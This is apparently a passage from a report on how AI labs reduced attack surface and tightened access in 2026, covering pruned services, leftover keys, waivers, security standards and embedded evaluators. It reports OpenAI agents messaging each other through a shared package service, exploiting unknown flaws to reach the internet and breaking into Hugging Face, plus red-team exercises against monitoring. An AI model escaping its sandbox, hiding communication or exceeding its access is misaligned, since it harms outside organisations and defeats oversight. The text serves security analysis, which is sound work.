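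A few weeks later, engineers check that the dashboard hasn't come back. Software that enforces a written configuration will rebuild it if the code still defines it, and restoring an old backup may bring back its accounts as well. The simplest test is to try the old address and credentials and confirm that both fail.

### The odds with fewer applications

If *n* applications each have an independent chance *p* of containing a flaw that an intruder could use in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

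1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a company has 40 internal applications and *p* is 2%. It could remove 25 of them, halve the flaw rate by patching, or do both.

| Invented figures | 40 applications | 15 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a usable flaw in each | 55% | 26% |
| 1% chance in each, after patching | 33% | 14% |

Engineers can remove an application without knowing what is wrong with it, but they have to find a flaw before they can patch it. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) makes this argument for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI models can do in cyberattacks and defence. Rohlf writes that fixing even a critical vulnerability gives no information about those that remain. In the example here, removing applications looks better than patching mainly because the reduction is larger. Removing 25 of 40 applications is a reduction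 of 62.5%, and patching about 62% of the flaws would have much the same effect.

The benefit also depends on which 25 applications the company removes, even if the average chance across all 40 is still 2%. If the 25 are neglected applications with a 3% chance each, the other 15 have a chance of only about 0.33% each, and removing the 25 cuts the overall chance from about 56% to 5%. If the 25 are simple applications with a 1% chance each, the other 15 have about 3.7% each, and the overall chance falls only to 43%. A company that measures its progress by the number of removals will be tempted to start with the simple applications, because nobody minds losing them.

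### Credentials and features that outlast the application

The 26% figure assumes that the retired applications add no risk. Suppose engineers shut down all 25 applications but leave one working key behind for each, and an intruder has a 1% chance a year of finding any given key in an old script or backup. The chance of at least one way in is then 43%, so more than half of the benefit of retiring the applications is lost.

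A leftover key may be more useful to an intruder than the application was. The application might have checked users' identities and shown only totals, whereas its key may open the underlying data directly. In the earlier invented example, retiring an analytics application cut an agent's reach from 100 to 40. If the application's key still works and somebody saved it in the code repository, which the agent can read, the agent's reach is 100 again. Revoking the key removes this route. The company can also easily set an alarm for attempts to use the revoked key, because no legitimate program should still be making them.

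Switching a feature off in the settings doesn't always make it unreachable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Rohlf's team used Claude to examine 25 projects. In OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, people who had not logged in could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature, even where administrators had explicitly excluded it. The maintainers' first correction left two gaps. After further changes, the amount of OpenSSH code reachable before login fell by roughly a fifth.

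That is a fifth of the code, but the risk may have fallen by a larger or smaller share. Anthropic also said that the flaws it found in code reachable before login were not immediately exploitable on their own. More worrying for administrators, 162 combinations of security settings produced no warning or explanation, and 94 of them disabled a protection. One pair of options, present in the software for 21 years, made a server accept anyone even when its administrator had set it to require a certificate. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, the projects together had more than 17,000 configuration options. Nobody can predict how all of these interact, so engineers who disable a feature should try to reach it from outside, just as they would test the address of a retired application.

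### Shared logins and libraries

The formula treats flaws in different applications as independent, but internal applications often share a login service and open-source libraries. Suppose half of each application's 2% comes from its own code and half from a library they all use. The table compares this case with the two extremes, where the full 2% comes from one source or the other.

| Chance that at least one application has a usable flaw (invented) | 40 applications | 15 applications |
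|---|---|---|
| All flaws independent | 55% | 26% |
| Half from a shared library | 34% | 15% |
| All from a shared library | 2% | 2% |

The falling percentages provide limited reassurance because the average number of vulnerable applications is about 0.8 out of 40 in every row, and in the bottom row all 40 become vulnerable in the same year. Pruning reduces the number of applications that a flaw in the library exposes from 40 to 15, but it does not make the flaw less likely as long as one application still uses the library.

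A shared login service is worse, since an intruder who controls it doesn't need a flaw in any of the applications.

When applications share a library, a single fix repairs all of them, but the company may have to wait for that fix. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* points out that most open-source projects have not committed to maintaining a high level of security, and recommends OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that helps identify unmaintained packages. By 2 November, according to a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026), maintainers of open-source software had received 5,087 reports of flaws found by Claude models and had patched 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports may be mistaken and many may be recent, so the share will probably rise. A company that can do without an affected package can remove it without waiting for a patch.

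### Anthropic's repairs and replacements

Anthropic retired "legacy infrastructure configurations" as well as shared services in its hardening effort. An old configuration can keep open a connection that newer rules would block. Neither the company's account nor Mathur's report on its further measures in November names the retired services or gives their number.

Anthropic has been more specific about repairs. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed laws to slow frontier development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps the company had taken voluntarily. In a passage that the technology blog Birchtree quotes in *AI thinks different*, he wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Birchtree adds that other companies have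 found far more.

The number reflects a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how secure the systems are now. If the search found nine in ten of the issues, about 2,000 remain, and if it found half, another 18,000 do. Amodei's passage doesn't divide the issues by severity, and some may have been trivial. It also doesn't indicate how many were in software that Anthropic could have done without. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a similar effort, a recent sprint in which more than 250 people found and fixed flaws across the company. Removing unneeded applications before such a search makes sense, because then nobody spends time repairing software that the company is about to delete.

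Mathur reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude is speeding up the work. The replacement gives the company control over repairs and could leave it with much less code to defend, because an open-source library often has many functions that any one user doesn't need.

One objection to replacing outside libraries with in-house code is that new code has new flaws, which years of use by other companies have not yet exposed. Suppose a library has 100,000 lines and one exploitable flaw per 5,000 lines, or 20 in total, and new code has five times as many flaws per line. If Anthropic needs only a small part of the library and can write it in 5,000 lines, the replacement has 5 flaws. If staff keep asking for missing functions and it grows to 30,000 lines, it has 30, and the company would have been safer with the original. With these invented figures, the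 replacement is safer only if it is shorter than a fifth of the original's length.

Careful checking can lower the flaw rate of new code, but it takes much longer than writing the code. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that Claude helped rewrite Anthropic's Messages API, the service through which customers' programs use its models, and that a week of AI coding was followed by months of verification. That project replaced Anthropic's own software, but checking would probably also take much longer than coding when replacing an outside product. If the company used Claude both to write and to check a replacement, the checks might miss mistakes Claude made in writing it.

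### The shared package service at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident shows a risk of repairing a shared service instead of removing it. OpenAI's agents needed software packages for their tasks. To keep sandboxes from contacting public registries directly, OpenAI ran a third-party package service on its own research network. Many sandboxes shared one credential for the service.

In May 2026, agents in training began to leave each other messages in the service. The shared credential allowed them to do this without exploiting a vulnerability. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used an unknown flaw in one of the service's older features to gain administrator rights. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it had rebuilt the service, blocked the parts known to be vulnerable and stopped giving new workloads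 the shared credential.

Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents found a different, previously unknown vulnerability and reached the internet through the service again. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI took several of the steps in pruning, including shutting the product down and revoking credentials, but then returned the same product to the same role. Its repairs addressed the known flaw but, as Rohlf's argument would suggest, gave no assurance against undiscovered flaws.

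Agents can't complete many programming tasks without packages, so OpenAI could hardly have switched off the service without replacing it. It could have copied the necessary packages into each sandbox before the task began, but an agent that needed another one would then have been stuck. A simpler service that only handed out files would have been a compromise, since the agents had to download packages but did not have to store anything of their own.

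The service also illustrates a more general objection to pruning, that a company may reduce the number of services by making the remaining ones larger. Sending all package requests through one internal service was a sensible way to reduce outside connections, but it gave thousands of agents a common target. Suppose a company merges ten applications, each with a 2% chance of a usable flaw and data worth 1, into one that holds all the data. If the merged application also has a 2% chance of a usable flaw, the chance of any break-in falls from about 18% to 2%, but the expected loss stays at 0.2 because a break-in now exposes everything. If the merged application is more complicated and its chance of a flaw is 5%, the expected loss rises to 0.5. A company should therefore judge a removal by its effect on reach, as the graph model does, rather than by the number of applications left.

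### The services OpenAI kept

OpenAI removed only some of its shared services after the incident. Its technical report says the services that high-risk code can still reach are being "isolated, restricted, or replaced". This is more cautious than patching them and leaving their connections unchanged.

OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the services the company kept. These vulnerabilities "gave [the agents] limited forms of internet access", according to an October statement that Business Standard quotes. OpenAI has since installed patches, tightened network restrictions and informed the vendors.

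This is the best evidence so far for removing services where possible, because OpenAI had already reduced the connections and still found flaws in nearly all that remained. However, the company doesn't say how many services there were or how limited the access was. The search was also unusually thorough. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A model acting outside its task might search much less thoroughly.

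The result also casts doubt on the 2% in the worked example. Removing 25 of 40 applications roughly halves the chance that at least one remaining application has a usable flaw if flaws are rare, but makes almost no difference if they are common.

| Chance of a usable flaw in each service (invented) | 40 services | 15 services | 3 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 26% | 6% |
| 20% | 99.99% | 96% | 49% |
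| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

If a capable model with enough computing power can find a way through nine services in ten, a company that keeps three should expect at least one to fail. Removing services still helps, because engineers can patch three more quickly than forty, watch them more closely and put a separate barrier behind each, but it can't replace those barriers. Removing the last three may not be possible, since OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, according to TechCentral.ie. A company that switched off its logging to close a route would also lose one way of noticing an intruder.

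The tests also uncovered weaknesses in the software that the services run on. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and to several open-source programs that isolate software. AI developers still need an operating system after removing internal applications, and a flaw at that level may affect every machine that runs the same version.

### Tools that staff rebuild

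People who lose their tools may build replacements. With a coding agent, a researcher could rebuild the comparison dashboard in an afternoon, perhaps on her own machine with a copy of her credentials. This would be worse than the original because nobody else would know about it. She might also upload the training results to an outside website that draws the same charts.

Even without such workarounds, applications accumulate quickly. If a company cuts its applications from 40 to 15 and its teams then add two a month, it will be back at 40 in about a year. To stay at 15 at that rate, it would have to remove applications after an average of seven and a half months. The company therefore has to prune regularly or add applications more slowly.

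A security review of new projects can limit the number of unnecessary applications added. Anthropic uses Claude to examine a project's design for possible vulnerabilities, with access to an index of company policies, earlier decisions and related systems. Once the security team trusted these assessments, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude judged the risk low enough. This saved most of the security team's time and probably gives staff less reason to avoid the review. But the number of applications may keep growing even if each project looks harmless by itself, so a reviewer should also ask whether an existing application already does the job and when the new one will expire.

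A company can also switch off everything in a category and restore only the items that qualify. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did this with research workloads in which models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed workloads individually before they could resume. This approach keeps forgotten items switched off, while ordinary pruning would leave them on until somebody found them.

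Anthropic's experience with its training environments, the sets of tasks on which its models practise, shows how such a review can both help and fail. In April 2026 it froze changes to these environments for about a month after finding that messy code had built up. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after their owners had fixed them. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewers of internal applications could easily make the same mistake, especially if they, like the tool's owner, want it back.

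## What tighter access costs, and how exceptions are handled

Staff ask for a retired tool or an old permission back because working without it takes longer. Outsiders can see part of the lost time when a company moves engineers from other work or starts a training run late. The rest is thousands of short waits, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on them.

### Engineering time

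Anthropic's effort in spring 2026 took roughly 150 product engineers away from their usual work. Most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer, so if the engineers were away for three months on average (a guess), the effort took about 450 person-months of their time. Anthropic also moved researchers out of pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks for rewards. Product teams stopped building most new features during the effort. Their return depended on meeting the exit criteria, not on a fixed date, so they could not have known at the start when they would go back.

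By the end of November, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making models behave as intended). Mathur reports that more than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders, who are probably harder to spare.

The only figure for OpenAI comes from one of the anonymous sources in The Indian Express, who said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August. The Indian Express didn't give the number of engineers or how long they were reassigned, so the two companies can't be compared.

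### Delayed research

OpenAI suspended research workloads after the Hugging Face incident and cleared them one by one. A significant number were still paused on 18 August, when OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Clearing workloads individually creates a queue. If 300 workloads are waiting and reviewers clear ten a day (invented figures), the average wait is about 15 working days. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research. If 60 of the 300 workloads were for that research, they would wait about three days on average and the other 240 about 18. This order doesn't reduce the total delay, but it shortens the wait for the research most likely to make the models safer.

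OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a larger run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September. The pause after the September escape took up to another eleven days.

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The article also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, a six-week delay now loses as much progress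 as a twelve-week delay would have then. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company isn't losing all of that progress.

### Refusals, slower debugging and less sharing

Tighter limits block some legitimate requests, as they did for about a fifth of the tasks in Noyan's agent experiment. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safety checks could also interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. Those checks screen for misuse rather than missing permissions, but both kinds of interruption take up users' time.

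Tighter access slows debugging because an engineer often can't tell which system to examine next until she has read the logs of the previous one. In an invented example, a fault runs through five systems and each access request takes 20 minutes, so she waits 100 minutes. If the fault has stopped a cluster of 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, the wait costs about $33,000. She could save 80 minutes by requesting access to all five systems at once, but she would have to guess which ones she needed and would probably ask for too many. A company can avoid much of this waiting by letting engineers read copies of the logs with the passwords removed.

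The hardest drawback to measure is that researchers share less. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and because it can lead to breakthroughs. A researcher who can't read about a related project may repeat an experiment that already failed there without anyone noticing.

Openness has also exposed sensitive information. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, which suggests that those channels contained information worth taking. In October 2026 the security firm Cathedral said it had gained access to Anthropic's Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included some business contact information and basic user account records.

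### Access limits and other safety work

Most of the published figures combine access limits with other work.

| Reported cost | What the company was working on | Share due to access limits and isolation |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 Anthropic engineers | Security, reliability and privacy | Unknown |
| Anthropic's one-month freeze on changes to training environments | Faulty training tasks and code | Little or none |
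| Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Protection of weights, and alignment | Unknown |
| OpenAI's paused research workloads | Stronger isolation and network limits | Probably most |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Hardening, testing and monitoring | Unknown |
| About 20% extra inference computing at OpenAI | Monitoring | None |

Anthropic has given two slightly different explanations for its pretraining delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that in October the company told investors it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property. Amodei's essay of 30 November, which seems to describe the same delay, adds alignment as a reason. Security may therefore have caused most of the delay, but neither explanation specifies how much of the time was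 due to each reason.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls this a "substantial compute tax". An ordinary permission check uses almost no computing power, so access limits mostly take up people's time. The paused workloads are the closest thing to a measure of that lost time, but OpenAI hasn't published how many there were or how long they waited.

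### Emergency access

A company can reduce these drawbacks by allowing exceptions. Suppose a program starts overwriting a training cluster's backups at three in the morning, and the engineer on duty doesn't have permission to stop it. She opens a sealed emergency account, which immediately alerts the security team. The system records her actions in a log she can't edit and ends her access after two hours. The next day, someone who wasn't involved reads the log, and engineers replace any password or key she used.

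An emergency account has to work even if the company's login service is down, since that outage may be the emergency. The account therefore bypasses some of the usual checks, and anyone who steals its credential can bypass them too. One precaution is to keep the credential offline and split it between two people.

People with deadlines will use emergency access for ordinary work if it is much faster than the normal route, for example if an approval takes two hours and the emergency account opens in two minutes. If they open the account 40 times a month, the security team will stop paying attention to the alarm it sets off and may miss an intruder who opens it. The company should make normal approvals faster and create a narrow permission for any job that repeatedly needs the emergency account.

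Changes made during an emergency can also outlast it. If the engineer opens a network connection to rescue the backups, that connection stays open after her access expires, unless the reviewer finds it in the log and closes it.

### Temporary waivers

A waiver exempts a system from a rule for a limited time. For example, an old data-processing program may be unable to prove its identity with a certificate, so the security team lets it connect without one for 60 days while its owners rewrite it. The waiver should name an owner, give the reason, limit the exception to specific connections and state an end date. It should also require some protection in the meantime, such as closer monitoring of those connections.

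Waivers become permanent when the owner leaves or keeps renewing them because the rewrite is never urgent. If a company grants five waivers a month, of which four end after two months and one never does, it will have about eight temporary waivers open at any time and 24 permanent ones after two years. Software can prevent this by sending a warning two weeks before the end date, closing the connection on that date, and requiring a more senior person to approve each renewal.

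Even a well-justified exception can be dangerous, because the software it connects to may be vulnerable. Business Standard reports that OpenAI kept some services for needs such as logging and authentication, and that nearly all of them turned out to be vulnerable.

A reviewer can also create an exception without calling it one. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments as false alarms, and each dismissal had the effect of a waiver with no owner or end date. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

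### Zones with different rules

Developers can also limit the burden of tighter access by applying the strictest rules only where the danger is greatest. In August, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra and for all other cyber-related work. Researchers working on less capable models could continue with fewer restrictions.

Such zones depend on each model being in the right one, and a model's abilities may change faster than its classification. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August, after Astra projects had already started, that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It paused the projects that didn't meet the stricter requirements. If it had let them finish under the old rules, its most dangerous model would have been in the less protected zone.

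A zone can also keep its name after its protection weakens. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified the sandboxes used to test new models, and that the company did not always check those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Anthropic is addressing a related mistake with controls that should prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intended.

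Exemptions based on purpose are even harder to enforce. Anthropic plans to experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt once the model is cleared for internal use. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The concern is fair because a better method for training models to follow instructions could make them both safer and more capable.

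### Whether companies put speed first

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. He thought this applied even to security against foreign adversaries.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees wrote to executives with concerns about the monitoring and security of new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, which makes this stronger evidence than recollections alone. The exchange was about the security of testing, though,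 and doesn't show that OpenAI rejected narrower permissions because of their cost.

The companies can point to the delays they have since accepted. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, but that its policy had committed it to a pause once a model reached the critical threshold, so it was partly keeping an earlier promise. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. He claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

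Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check either the original November date or the day training eventually starts, and that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new models on 9 November. It still argues that the company did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors don't seem to have considered a six-week delay very costly, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

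Much of the dispute is about different periods. The staff complaints mostly concern decisions made before August 2026, and the long delays came later, so OpenAI may well have put speed first before August and accepted more delay since. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping. None of this evidence shows what either company would do if it were about to lose the lead because of a delay.

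Competition also affects some security measures more than others. A company has a commercial reason to pay for protecting its weights, because this protects its lead. When it prevents its models from attacking other organisations, much of the benefit goes to those organisations, and its competitors gain from the delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for one company acting alone, because research teams would in effect have to move into them. OpenAI's October policy is less drastic because it removes the models' internet access during training without requiring researchers to relocate.

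### Whether automation makes narrow permissions cheap

OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. If they do, companies may no longer have to choose between speed and narrow permissions. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's systems already sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, though people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that one of its agents found 13 weaknesses in his personal website in about 15 minutes, then worked on them for an hour. A personal website is much simpler than a research cluster. An OpenAI security engineer says thousands of researchers build and change environments on such clusters, and these environments need many different resources.

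Automation should help most with finding out which permissions a program uses and drafting narrower ones. Suppose this takes an engineer seven hours per service, and testing the result and getting the owner's agreement takes another three. If a model does the first part, narrowing the permissions of 500 services takes engineers 1,500 hours instead of 5,000. The remaining work would still take one person most of a year.

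A model could also approve routine access requests, which would shorten the waits during debugging. But if it approved access to model weights, that would remove the second person whose judgement the rule was meant to require, and an intruder might deceive the model. Automated testing also takes computing power, and OpenAI has reserved a substantial amount for continuous attacks on its own defences, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat.

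Experience in 2026 supports a modest version of the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the most capable models and used them for security, but still reassigned many engineers and delayed research. Part of that disruption came from repairing old systems, which was a one-off task. Keeping permissions narrow afterwards may take much less work, but neither company has published figures that would show this.

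## Standards, legal duties and outside checks

A company that has narrowed its permissions could show this with a few figures. Most of them come from records it already needs to run its approval system and network filters, so collecting them should take little work.

### Figures that would show narrow access

The most useful figure is the number of accounts that can reach the model weights. It should count staff accounts, service accounts and AI agents, whether they have explicit permission or can reach the weights through another service. A company with just-in-time access should also report how many accounts may request it, since an intruder could try to use any of them.

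The share of granted permissions used in the past quarter shows how much surplus access remains. If 500 agents hold 20 permissions each and use 2,000 of the 10,000, the share is 20%. Withdrawing 6,000 unused permissions raises it to 50%. But the share also rises if agents start reading files they have no reason to read, so it means little without the total number of permissions granted.

Time to revoke is how long an account or key keeps working after its owner leaves or someone reports it stolen. Suppose 95% of revocations take an hour and the rest take 30 days because nobody remembered a key saved in a script. The median is one hour and the mean about 37 hours, but an intruder will look for the keys that last 30 days. A company should therefore publish its slowest revocation times.

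A developer could also report how many services the code in each cluster can contact, though merging services can lower this number without reducing what the code can access.

Penetration testing covers all the barriers together, but a run of failed attempts is weaker evidence of security than it looks. If each attempt had a 14% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. It takes about 60 failures to cast the same doubt on a success rate of 5%, and the result applies to real attackers only if the testers are equally skilled.

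Anthropic and OpenAI give none of the first four figures in their accounts of the 2026 hardening work. They are more open about break-in attempts, and OpenAI has described in words what its own testing agents found. METR's *Updates*, the evaluator's list of publications, includes two outside exercises. In one, reported in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents. In the other, reported in October, one person each from METR and Redwood Research did the same with OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but they mainly tested whether the companies would notice misbehaviour and, to a much lesser extent, how much a single account can access.

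Security is a poor reason for withholding the number of accounts that can reach the weights, because an attacker who learns that there are 30 still doesn't know which ones they are.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report published in May 2024 by the American research institute RAND, gave the industry a common security scale. It defines five levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

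| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority |

RAND advised developers to gather all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to access them. RAND's security levels describe a result, so two companies could reach the same level with different numbers of accounts. The levels are also hard to verify. A company may not notice if a state steals its weights, so the absence of a known theft would not confirm that it meets SL4.

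In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Anthropic has since launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and by April 2026 it had replaced its goal of starting them with more detailed goals for the work.

### What developers promise

Anthropic came closest to promising narrow access in October 2024, when it described its plans for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for more dangerous models. It planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to model weights with temporary access limited to the smallest necessary set of permissions. Employees would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and obtain approval. Anthropic also planned research tools that work without direct access to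 the weights, and an automatically compiled inventory of its software. It described these plans as non-binding.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company put the standard into effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. That month, it also amended its policy so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Almost a year later, its security team was still cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights. Some of those accounts may have had only ordinary rights on these systems, and the 2024 plan did not cover such rights. If any had greater rights, either the company had not finished carrying out the plan or the access had built up again.

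Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's policy originally rested on if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeded a certain level of capability was supposed to trigger stricter safeguards, for example against theft of its weights. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections or better ones. Most of the stricter limits on access are among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. These limits include central control over third-party applications and internal compartments that restrict what an AI model could sabotage. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic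 recommends security roughly at SL4 and restrictions that bind even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

Anthropic justifies the separation as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one pauses to add protections and the others carry on. This argument is reasonable for pauses, and perhaps for the enormous expense of resisting a determined state. It is much weaker for limiting the number of accounts that can read the weights, because a company can cut that number whatever its competitors do and has a commercial reason to do so.

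The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and either to keep its practices in line with the report or to disclose noteworthy deviations. The February 2026 report has a section on notable security controls. If Anthropic included the number of accounts with access to weights in that section, it would have to disclose any substantial increase later.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework relies on multi-party approval and regular reviews. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels, recommending roughly SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Using RAND's scale makes the framework easy to compare with others, but like the RAND levels, it does not specify how many accounts may have access.

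According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023. GovAI worries that some may use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

### Duties under European and American law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains what this involves. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

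The code is the most specific of these documents on access. Signatories should explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and audit it at least every six months. They should also keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights. A signatory may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

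Because the rule includes software, it covers service accounts and presumably AI agents. Six months is a fairly long interval between audits. It leaves an unneeded permission in place for three months on average, or nine months if each audit catches only half of such permissions. The rule concerns weights, so it doesn't address broad access to code of the kind reported at OpenAI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 and also relies on a published framework.

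Under SB 53, a developer largely sets its own legal duty. A company that promises monthly reviews of every account with access to weights can break the law by skipping one, while a competitor that promises "appropriate access controls" can review its accounts once a year and probably comply. The law makes a precise promise more useful to the public, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise against making one.

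| | Who may access weights | How often someone must review it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | ASL-3 protections continue; stricter limits are recommendations | Risk Report every three to six months | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's governance framework | People with approval from several others | "Regularly", for use of unreleased models | Written to meet Californian and EU rules |
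| EU code of practice | Only the people and software that need access | At least every six months | Voluntary way of meeting a binding duty |
| SB 53 | The developer decides and publishes its practices | Yearly, for the framework as a whole | Binding |

Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its scaling policy or differ from it, so that the policy can concentrate on its central measures. The blogger thezvi is more critical, concluding from the separate framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". The two documents needn't conflict, but anyone who wants to know which promises about access carry a legal penalty if broken has to read the SB 53 framework, which is less prominent than the scaling policy.

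### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Under published frameworks, outsiders still have to rely on a company's word about what happens on its network. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside it with access similar to an employee's. He argued more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. Anthropic and several other companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

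Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's staff may share other information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

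METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms resulted from some bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

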